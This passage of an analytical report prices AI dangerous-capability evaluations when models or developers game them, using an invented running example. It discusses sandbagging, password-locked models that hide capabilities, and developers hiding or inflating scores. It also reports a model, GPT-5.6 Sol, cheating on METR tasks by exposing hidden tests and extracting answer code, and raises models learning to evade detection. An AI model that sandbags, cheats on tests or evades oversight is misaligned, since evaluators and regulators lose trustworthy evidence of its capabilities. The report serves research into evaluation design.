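| 100 points (strictest) | at most one such answer | "almost useless" even for a relatively short free period |

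This pattern probably occurs because a lenient limit lets a capable agent score well for a while before it has to hold back, which an incompetent agent can't do. Under a strict limit, both score close to zero from the start.

In the running example, a clean result from test B is too weak to justify free release when the gaming rate is 0.5. Suppose the developer also checks every model that passes for sandbagging and restricts those it flags. If the check wrongly flags 10% of the passing models that aren't sandbagging, it has to catch at least 36% of the sandbaggers for test B and the check together to be worth anything. If it catches 90%, they are worth 7.3 units, about three-quarters of what test B is worth without gaming. These rates are invented, because the simulated curves can't supply rates for a real model.

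A real evaluator would also lack most of the information the test requires: how every available action would score, the limit the agent believes is in force, and how long the agent expects to be free afterwards. In the simulations, the incompetent agent always took the safest action, but a real model with moderate ability would be harder to distinguish from a sandbagger. Dyer and colleagues also acknowledge that an advanced agent could anticipate this test and change its behaviour to avoid detection. An evaluator who relied on the simulated error rates would then repeat the trusting developer's mistake by wrongly trusting a second test.

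They suggest keeping the agent from knowing how strict the limit is or how much freedom it will have if it passes, because hiding either makes sandbagging easier to detect. This conflicts with using tests as a deterrent. An AI that doesn't expect a bad result to prevent its release has no reason to hide its abilities, but it also has no reason to behave well. A funder should therefore ask whether a proposed test is meant to measure the model or restrain it, because secrecy that improves the measurement can remove the test's value as a restraint.

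## When developers prepare for the test

A developer can game a test even if its model doesn't recognise the test and has no goals of its own. The developer can read a published test, train the model on similar tasks, try several versions in private and submit whichever gets the result it wants. A test that looks exactly like real use may stop a model from hiding its abilities, but the developer can still disguise them beforehand.

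A developer that has prepared its model for the test knows how little the result means, so the loss falls on anyone who relies on the result without knowing about the preparation. From here on, the decision maker in the running example is a regulator that counts all the harm.

### Hiding danger and inflating scores

Developers want low scores on tests that lead to restrictions and high scores on tests that attract customers. The same set of biology or hacking questions can serve both purposes, so a regulator could see developers preparing either to lower their scores or to raise them.

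It is technically possible to hide a model's dangerous capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned "password-locked" models to hide specific capabilities. These models were built for research and are not evidence that any company has hidden capabilities to pass a safety test.

Evidence of inflated scores is easier to find. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) cites two studies in which OpenAI's models did significantly better on benchmarks published before the model than on later ones, after adjusting for difficulty. Developers can produce this pattern without intending to. *C²LEVA* (2024) distinguishes developers that train on test data deliberately from those that do so by accident.

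Hiding lowers a test's sensitivity, and inflation lowers its specificity. The table shows how each affects the value of test B if the regulator always follows the result.

| Preparation | Value at a prior of 0.3 (units) | Value at a prior of 0.1 (units) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| Hiding turns 20% of the flags on dangerous models into clean results | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Inflation turns 20% of the clean results on safe models into flags | 7.1 | 4.0 |

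Hiding does more damage at the higher prior because only clean results change the decision there. At the lower prior, only flags change the decision, so inflation does more damage.

Some preparation changes the model's real ability, and then the result is correct. An evaluation should flag a model if practice on virology questions has made it more useful to an attacker, and should clear a model if its developer has removed the dangerous knowledge altogether. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), which concerns automated decisions about people, uses the word "gaming" only for changes that make someone look more eligible than they are.

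### Submitting the best of several versions

A developer can also improve its result by choosing which version to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a ranking of AI models, before releasing Llama 4.

Suppose a developer runs test B on several versions of a dangerous model and submits one that passes. Each version has a 10% chance of passing. If the errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five versions passes. Extra attempts also help safe models pass, but test B's value to a regulator that trusts it still falls from 9.6 units with one version to 1.7 with five, and to slightly below zero with six.

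Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so extra attempts help less than this. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how large a leaderboard lead must be to hold up under this kind of selection. In their main example, 27 related versions need the same margin as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. If that range applied here, the test would be worth between 1.7 and −11.9 units. An outsider can't narrow the range, because the losing versions and their scores are private.

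The regulator can undo much of the damage by retesting the submitted version with new questions. If the version passed by luck, test B has its usual 90% chance of flagging it on the retest.

### Narrow or broad training

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies how an evaluator's choice of what to reveal affects what a developer trains for. In its setup, society cares about many tasks, some more than others. The evaluator knows only some of them, and the developer may know others from its private benchmarks. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer trains a model to get the highest expected score, and the evaluator then runs the test. The evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters, including tasks the evaluator doesn't know about.

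If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to train for anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no such test can guarantee the best model for society when the evaluator's list omits some relevant tasks. Their proof relies on a worst case in which an omitted task matters more than all the listed ones.

Now suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a hidden set. The developer's best response is to train for every task it thinks could be in the set, in proportion to how likely each one is. The loss to society is then at most

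4 × B × D

where B is the largest difference between any two models on any one task, and D measures how far the developer's expectations are from the tasks' real importance, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a well-informed developer assumes that the evaluator knows as much as it does, it will train even for tasks the evaluator has never considered. An evaluator with a short list can therefore do better by hiding it.

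The formula's guarantee is informative only when D is below one-quarter, because the loss can never exceed B anyway.

A single task also gives a very noisy score. Using k tasks divides the variance by roughly k but shows the developer more of the set each time. After t rounds, if the evaluator never changes how it picks tasks, the bound becomes

4 × B × kt / (kt + N)

where N is the total number of tasks. With 400 tasks and eight per round, it stops guaranteeing anything in the 17th round.

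The evaluator can recover by using reports of failures in real use, or audits of what the test covers, to find and fill gaps in its test. The faster it corrects the test, the more tasks it can use per round, and Truong and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for the best number. With 400 tasks, a correction rate of 10% a round and a standard deviation of 0.5 between task scores, the rule gives three or four per round. That is far too few for a dangerous-capability evaluation, and it follows from treating a unit of score variance and a unit of lost social value as equally bad.

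Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation built from 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a large multi-subject exam. The simulated tasks drew on eight skills, and the evaluator knew only the tasks that used four of them. The developer never had a reason to train the other four skills, however many of the known tasks the evaluator published. When tasks were drawn at random, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best model for society. Leakage over 200 rounds caused a loss of only a few thousandths of a point on a 0-to-1 scale, far below the bound.

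### Why keeping questions out of training isn't enough

The usual defence against preparation is to keep test questions out of the training data. Even with exact copies removed, information about the test can leak in several ways. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists training examples that share a source with the test, near-duplicates that a text search misses, and repeated attempts at the same hidden test, which reveal information through the scores alone.

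A developer can train on the same kind of task without seeing any test questions, so even a perfect filter wouldn't solve the problem that Truong and colleagues describe. *Task Contamination* (2023) attributes GPT-3.5-turbo's improvement over early GPT-3 models on some tasks to training on examples of those tasks. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, even limited extra data from Chatbot Arena produced relative gains of up to 112% on a test set from the same source.

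Truong and colleagues assume that the developer wants high scores and that society wants a capable model. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer may want low scores and society may want a model that lacks the capability. The argument about coverage seems to apply here too. A developer that knows which three virology tasks a regulator will use can suppress only those three, while one that doesn't know has to suppress dangerous virology knowledge in general. But choosing questions at random doesn't help if the developer has trained the model to recognise the format of a test, or to hide all such knowledge from anyone without a password.

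### Why the most accurate test may not be the best one

Economists have studied the same problem in credit scores, school exams and car emissions. Some car makers installed defeat devices, which cut emissions only during tests. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) use this example in *Test Design under Falsification* to ask what test a regulator should choose when the tested party can fake its result at a cost.

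A simplified version of Perez-Richet and Skreta's model shows how raising the pass mark can counter faking. Suppose each AI model has a true safety margin between −100 and 100, and the regulator wants to approve those at 0 or above. Faking one point costs the developer 2% of what approval is worth to it. With a pass mark of 0, developers will fake the result for any model between −50 and 0. If the regulator raises the mark to 50, even a model just below 0 would need more than 50 points of faking, which costs more than approval is worth. Developers will still fake the difference for models between 0 and 50, so every safe model passes and no dangerous one does. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification. A regulator that judged the test by its accuracy on unfaked results would reject it, because without faking, every model between 0 and 50 fails.

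If faking costs only 0.8% a point, even a pass mark of 100 doesn't deter developers whose models are between −25 and 0. The best test then approves some of these models at random. A model at −10 would need 110 points of faking, at a cost of 88%, so a 12% chance of approval without faking leaves its developer nothing to gain by cheating. The test approves some dangerous models on purpose, which seems perverse, because otherwise all the models in this range would pass.

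When faking costs nothing, a test can be informative only if the faking can be detected. This matters for AI because fine-tuning a model to hide a capability may cost little compared with the value of a release. Perez and Skreta, in an earlier version of *Test Design Under Falsification*, found that the best test keeps at least half the value of full information. If that held in the running example, the best test would be worth at least 7 of the 14 units.

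Developers also differ in how well they can game a test. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that as the stakes rise, a score becomes more informative about the ability to game and less informative about the quality the test is meant to measure. The follow-up, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), concludes that a decision maker should commit in advance to giving the score less weight than the data seem to justify.

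In their example, a naive decision maker gives the score a weight of 1. People then game it, the decision maker lowers the weight in response, and the weight eventually settles at 0.7. A weight of 0.6 does better because it gives people less reason to game. If gaming ability is unrelated to quality, their formulas imply an average squared error of about 0.87 at a weight of 1, 0.30 at 0.7 and 0.27 at 0.6, where 1.0 is the error from ignoring the score. The commitment to 0.6 has to be binding, because the score becomes more reliable at that weight and the decision maker will be tempted to raise it again.

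The same thing can happen with test B. Suppose developers try harder to game a test that matters more, so the gaming rate is half the share of clean results that lead to free release.

| Share of clean results that lead to free release | Gaming rate | Value of test B (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | −3.9 |
| 71% (where a regulator that keeps adjusting ends up) | 0.36 | 0 |
| 36% (the best commitment) | 0.18 | 1.7 |

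The regulator could send the remaining 64% of clean results to a second test. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) finds that in many decisions with two options, a decision maker who limits what she can observe does as well as one who formally commits in advance.

Making a test harder to game can increase gaming. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that this can happen when scores set prices, such as wages or credit terms, and gaming accounts for most of the variation in scores. Making the score somewhat harder to game then raises people's trust in it faster than it reduces opportunities for gaming. This doesn't happen when people compete by rank for a fixed number of places. Safeguards that get stricter as a score rises seem closer to prices than to a competition for places, so a funder of AI tests shouldn't assume that a partial fix will reduce gaming.

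Raising the stakes of a test can make its scores more predictive. *Stakes and Signals* compared similar Brazilian students who took the same exam either for school accountability or for admission to top universities. When admission was at stake, the score gap between rich and poor students was wider, probably because wealthier students prepared more, yet the scores predicted college outcomes better. Exam preparation may teach skills that students need at university, but preparing a model to hide a dangerous capability does nothing to make it safer.

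### What a test is worth over its life

Developers learn about a test as regulators keep using it. Suppose a regulator uses test B for six decisions while the gaming rate rises from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. The test is worth 9.6, 6.9, 4.2 and 1.5 units for the first four decisions and nothing for the last two, a total of 22.2. Without gaming, it would be worth 57.6 units over the six decisions. A regulator that kept trusting the advertised accuracy would lose 5.1 units on the last two decisions, reducing the total to 17.1.

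Ageing also reduces the value of the original upgrade. Test B is worth 36 units more than test A over six decisions if nobody games either test. If both age at this rate, test A is worth 5.1 units in total, so the upgrade is worth only 17.1.

The next table compares ways to improve test B for a regulator that knows the gaming rate. The effects of secrecy and renewal are assumptions.

| Investment | Total value over six decisions (units) | Gain (units) |
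|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | |
| Raise sensitivity to 1 | 33.0 | 10.8 |
| Keep the test secret, so that gaming rises half as fast | 37.4 | 15.2 |
| Make the test perfectly accurate when new | 40.0 | 17.8 |
| Replace the test once, after the third decision | 41.4 | 19.2 |
| Replace it after every second decision | 49.5 | 27.3 |

Replacing test B once is worth more than making it perfect, because a perfect test that developers learn to game loses its value too. The first replacement adds 19.2 units and the second only 8.1. The benefits of secrecy and replacement overlap, so secrecy adds 8.1 units instead of 15.2 if the regulator already plans to replace the test once.

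Renewal works this well only if it removes the advantage of everything developers have learned. New questions of the same kind don't undo training on that kind of task. If half of the gaming comes from leaked questions and half from such training, replacing the questions after the third decision adds only about 7 units, less than half the gain from secrecy. A funder should therefore ask whether a renewal budget pays for new kinds of tasks or just new questions. New kinds of tasks may be added slowly. HELM, a public benchmark suite, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues, although researchers were publishing hundreds a year.

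Secrecy has a different weakness, because the evaluator usually has to show the questions to the developer's system. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) recommends treating any test sent through a company's interface as compromised for all that company's models, if the company might use the data for training. A secret test may therefore stay fresh for one decision about each of six developers, but not for six decisions about the same developer. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, if the developer agreed to hand over the weights.

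Secret tests are also harder for outsiders to audit, but a regulator doesn't have to hide everything. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues that decision makers can usually disclose a lot without enabling gaming, because people can exploit only information about things they can easily change. A regulator could publish the capability it tests for, the danger threshold and the test's past error rates, and keep only the tasks private.

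## Pricing a test whose accuracy cannot be checked

The comparison of secrecy with renewal assumed that the regulator knows the gaming rate. Testers rarely know it, and sometimes it isn't clear how to score even a fully recorded run. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time) of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had run in the same agent software. METR defines cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, Sol's trial submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR treats such runs.

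| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left it with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

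### When the scoring rule makes the decision

The next table compares the three estimates with four danger thresholds. The thresholds are invented, except for 291 hours, which Bova used in his simulations.

| Danger threshold | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating runs discarded | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | flag | flag | flag |
| 50 hours | clear | flag | flag |
| 150 hours | clear | clear | flag |
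| 291 hours | clear | clear | unknown |

With a threshold of 50 hours, a developer using METR's standard method would release Sol freely, because even the top of the interval is below the threshold. Under either of the other rules, it would restrict the release based on the same runs. The highest estimate is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest. If horizons double every four months, the choice of rule moves the apparent date of crossing the threshold by at least a year and a half.

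No rule for scoring stolen answers is right for every decision. If a model steals the answer to a 50-hour task, counting that as success can flag a safe model, because the theft doesn't show that the model can do 50 hours of work. Counting it as failure can clear a dangerous model that could have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. In a test of hacking ability, the theft may itself be evidence of the skill being tested.

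Counting cheating as failure can distort results in the same way as hiding in the last section, and counting it as success can distort them in the same way as inflation. With that section's rates and priors, a developer that would otherwise restrict the model should count cheating as success, and one that would otherwise release it should count cheating as failure. Gekker and colleagues advise agreeing on the danger threshold before seeing the scores, and the same applies to the scoring rule.

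METR instead judged Sol from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places Sol below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. The time-horizon runs probably contributed little to either judgment. METR's evidence is a weak substitute for a measurement, because a trend can't rule out a sudden jump and the scores came from the company whose model was being evaluated.

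METR's public list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, had no entry for Sol in early September. METR publishes only figures it can stand behind, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks used for that list. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

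Astra came out after Sol, so Astra's figure of roughly 40 hours makes 270 hours for Sol look far too high. But if Astra's figure also counts cheating as failure, it could be too low for the same reason as the 11.3-hour figure. Longer tasks extend the range METR can measure, but they don't resolve how to score a run in which the model cheats.

### Why ground truth is missing

Measuring a test's sensitivity requires models known to be dangerous, and measuring its specificity requires models known to be safe. Doctors can often check a diagnostic test with a biopsy, or wait to see who falls ill. The equivalent check for a test of biological weapons capability would be to let people try to make a weapon, which no tester can allow.

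Waiting for real attacks would reveal very little about whether an AI system is dangerous. On Righetti's central figures, the chance of a year without an engineered epidemic is 98.9% with a dangerous AI system and 99.8% without one. A year without an epidemic is therefore almost no evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of 0.99.

Trials with harmless stand-ins come closer, but they are slow. By the time a funder learns from a trial like Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial how accurate a test was, developers have already replaced the models tested.

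A failure during a test is also ambiguous, because it may reflect incompetence, sandbagging, poor prompts, the wrong tools or too few tokens. METR points to a similar ambiguity in misconduct. It found Sol's overt cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If future models misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection, and it thinks a traditional test before release can't rule this out. The rate of cheating a tester observes is the true rate multiplied by the share that gets caught. If the observed rate falls from 10% to 5%, the model may be cheating half as often, or the tester may be catching half as large a share.

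Developers can compare a test with real work when the capability is safe to observe. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents raised their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam, compares such records with METR's benchmark. It finds that, at 80% reliability, the time horizon projected from benchmarks is 33 times as long as the tasks AI completes at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

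These ratios are rough because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and the benchmark horizon is an extrapolation. The measures also differ, since METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and a specialist who knows it well could be up to ten times faster. A check of this kind can still expose an error that repeating the benchmark would never reveal, but nobody can run the same check on bioweapons.

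METR's time horizons depend on human task times that are partly estimated. When METR (2026) introduced the suite that it later used for Sol, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though doubling times moved by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, and recommends publishing diagnostic plots with every horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved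 some of the hardest tasks in the suite. These are all ordinary measurement errors, whereas Sol's estimates differ by a factor of at least 24 because of the scoring rule alone.

Outsiders may also be unable to see the testers' evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports one published finding, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclosed where they depended on redacted material, but readers can't check how it weighed that material.

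### Estimating accuracy from two imperfect tests

Medical statisticians can estimate the accuracy of two tests even when no biopsy is available to confirm who is ill. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to do this by giving both tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of the disease.

For AI, the populations might be 200 small models and 200 large ones. If π is the share of dangerous models in a population, the share that both tests flag is

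π × sensitivity of A × sensitivity of B + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity of A) × (1 − specificity of B)

Similar formulas give the shares that only A flags, only B flags and neither flags. The expected results below use tests A and B from the running example and assume that 10% of the small models and 50% of the large ones are dangerous.

| Result | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests flag | 7.2% | 32% |
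| Only test A flags | 8.8% | 8% |
| Only test B flags | 10.8% | 18% |
| Neither flags | 73.2% | 42% |

Each column adds up to 100%, so it contains three independent numbers, and the two columns together contain six. There are also six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the share of dangerous models in each population. An analyst can solve for all six from this table alone.

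This works only if the populations differ in their share of dangerous models and each test is equally accurate in both. The tests' errors must also be independent, so that test B is no more likely to miss a dangerous model that test A missed than one that test A caught. The equations have a second solution, with the dangerous and safe labels swapped, so the analyst must assume that the tests flag dangerous models more often than safe ones.

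Gaming breaks the independence assumption, because a model that hides its abilities on one test will probably hide them on the other. Suppose that 40% of dangerous models hide so well that both tests flag them only as often as safe models, 10% of the time. Solving the equations then counts these models as safe, which puts the share of dangerous models at 6% and 30% instead of 10% and 50%. It also gives test B a sensitivity of 0.9, when the true figure is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. More data wouldn't reveal the error, because the wrong estimates fit the data perfectly. In the running example, test B is worth nothing at its true sensitivity, but the estimate of 0.9 would value it at 9.6 units.

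Gaming can also break the assumption of equal accuracy if large models recognise tests and small ones don't. Suppose large dangerous models escape half of the flags they would otherwise get, independently on each test, and small ones escape none. The solution then gives both tests a negative false-flag rate, which is impossible, so the analyst at least knows that an assumption has failed.

Independence can fail without any gaming, for example when neither of two written virology exams measures laboratory skill. The method then estimates how well each exam detects the knowledge they both measure, which an analyst could mistake for how well the exam detects danger. A funder using the method should therefore pair tests with different weaknesses, such as a written exam and a laboratory trial.

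The number of models is a practical limit. With 20 models in each population instead of 200, the expected number of small models that both tests flag is 1.4, so one model more or less would change the estimates considerably.

### Models with a known capability

Password-locked models can serve as an artificial reference because anyone with the password can confirm the hidden capability is there. Testers without the password run the evaluation, and the share of these models they flag is an estimate of the evaluation's sensitivity to this kind of hiding.

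If test B flags 18 of 20 such models, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 0.68 to 0.99. In the running example, the test is then worth between 3.1 and 12.2 units. If it flags 180 of 200, the interval is 0.85 to 0.94 and the value is between 8.1 and 10.7.

The interval covers only chance variation among models whose capabilities were hidden in the same way. A model that learned on its own to recognise tests might be much harder to catch, in which case adding more planted models would narrow the interval but leave the estimate wrong. In the 2025 audit *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, testers could not reliably tell models with planted sandbagging from benign ones, and the ten models in the study were too few to estimate detection rates.

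Planted models can therefore reveal a weakness in a test that a developer could exploit, but a test that catches them may still miss models that hide the capability in other ways. Testers could strengthen a good result by having several independent teams hide the capability, each with its own method and without knowing how the test works.

### Whether to check the test or improve it

A developer can price a validation study, which measures how accurate a test is, like any other information. The study is valuable because it helps the developer decide whether to rely on the test.

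Suppose the gaming rate g for test B is 0 with probability 0.7 and 0.8 with probability 0.3. The average rate is 0.24, so in the running example the test is worth 9.6 − 27 × 0.24 = 3.12 units. This value is the weighted average of a gain of 9.6 units if nobody games the test and a loss of 12.0 units if g is 0.8.

If a validation study reveals g first, the developer can use the test when g is 0 and restrict every model when g is 0.8. The developer's expected gain is then 0.7 × 9.6 = 6.72 units, which is 3.60 more than without the study. If the funder instead paid to raise the test's sensitivity from 0.9 to 1.0, the test would be worth 12.6 − 30 × 0.24 = 5.40 units. That is a gain of 2.28, so in this example the validation study is worth more than the improvement in sensitivity.

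The order changes with the probability of gaming.

| Probability that g is 0.8 | Value of test B (units) | Gain from learning g | Gain from raising sensitivity to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 5.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 45% | 0 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |

If the probability that the test is unsound is below about 21%, improving the test is worth more than studying whether it is sound. The study is most valuable at about 44%, where the developer is indifferent between using the test and ignoring it. Above 44%, the study is still valuable even though nobody should trust the test as it stands, because there is a fair chance that the study would show it to be sound.

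Improving the test is also worth more than the study if the worst plausible gaming is mild. If g is either 0 or 0.3, test B is worth using in both cases, so learning which is true would not change the decision to use it, and the study is worth zero. Raising the sensitivity still adds 2.7 units if the probability of gaming is 30%.

The results also depend on what the developer would do without a test. At a prior of 0.1, the developer would release freely, so test B does no harm even when g is 0.8. A validation study is again worth nothing, while raising the sensitivity to 1.0 adds about 0.8 units.

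These figures assume that the study always gives the right answer. Suppose it detects gaming with probability d and raises a false alarm with probability f. At a 30% probability of gaming, if the developer follows its result, the gain is

3.60 × d − 6.72 × f

False alarms are harmful because they lead the developer to discard a good test. With a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the study is worth 2.2 units, slightly less than the improvement. Error rates matter for studies of planted models, which may fail to detect the kind of gaming that actually occurs.

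A study is also worth less the longer it takes. If the losses build up evenly over 20 months and the developer uses the unchecked test in the meantime, a six-month study is worth 70% of 3.60, or 2.5 units. A study that takes longer than about seven months is worth less than an immediate improvement in sensitivity. The result may also go out of date, because developers keep learning about the test. Learning g at the start is worth 36 units if g stays the same over ten releases, but the first study is worth only 7.2 if g can change after two.

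The developer could also buy a different test. Suppose a test as accurate as B that nobody could game cost 4 units. Buying it would have a net value of 5.6 units, which is more than relying on test B unchecked. Checking test B first and buying the replacement only if the study finds gaming would be worth 8.4 units before the cost of the study. The option to buy a replacement therefore lowers the value of the study from 3.6 units to 2.8, because the developer has a better alternative if it doesn't check.

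Mayne argues in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that tests should also be checked because funders and researchers use their results to decide which risks to work on. A misleading test can therefore misdirect money and effort far beyond the release it was meant to inform. He suspects that alarming demonstrations do more good than harm when judged on funding alone, because they attract new money. But he thinks overstated results also damage the field's credibility and make it harder to tell whether safety research is working. He gives no figures for these effects, and the running example leaves them out, so it may undervalue validation.

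### Reporting a range when no probability is defensible

The 30% probability of gaming is invented, like the rest of the running example, and for a real test there may be no good basis for any figure. In that case, the analyst can report the test's value across the range of gaming rates consistent with the evidence.

| What the evidence supports | Value of following test B (units) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about g | −17.4 to 9.6 |
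| g is at most 0.8 | −12.0 to 9.6 |
| g is 0 or 0.8, and the probability of 0.8 is between 10% and 50% | −1.2 to 7.4 |
| g is at most 0.2 | 4.2 to 9.6 |

The break-even gaming rate is worth reporting alongside the range. For test B at a prior of 0.3, it is 0.36, so a reader only needs to judge whether models or developers could turn more than about a third of the flags into clean results. In the last row of the table, following the test is better at every rate in the range than restricting every model, so the exact rate doesn't affect that decision.

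If the range includes zero, the developer still has to decide whether to follow the test. A developer that wants the best worst-case outcome would ignore the test and restrict every model. It could instead minimise its greatest possible regret, where regret is the difference between the outcome and what the best choice would have achieved. If g could be 0 or 0.8, the greatest regret is 12.0 units from following the test and 9.6 from ignoring it, so this rule also favours restriction. The two rules could disagree if a false clearance were somewhat less harmful, so the analyst should report the rule along with the range.

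A range can also be enough to decide whether to pay for a validation study. If the probability that g is 0.8 lies between 10% and 50%, a perfect study is worth between 1.2 and 5.3 units. Whatever the probability in that range, the study is worth buying if it costs less than 1.2 and not if it costs more than 5.3. Between those prices, the decision depends on a probability that the analyst can't defend, and the report should say so. Even an analyst with no idea of the gaming rate g can set a ceiling. With the other figures in the running example fixed, a validation study is worth at most 6.2 units for a single decision under any beliefs about g.
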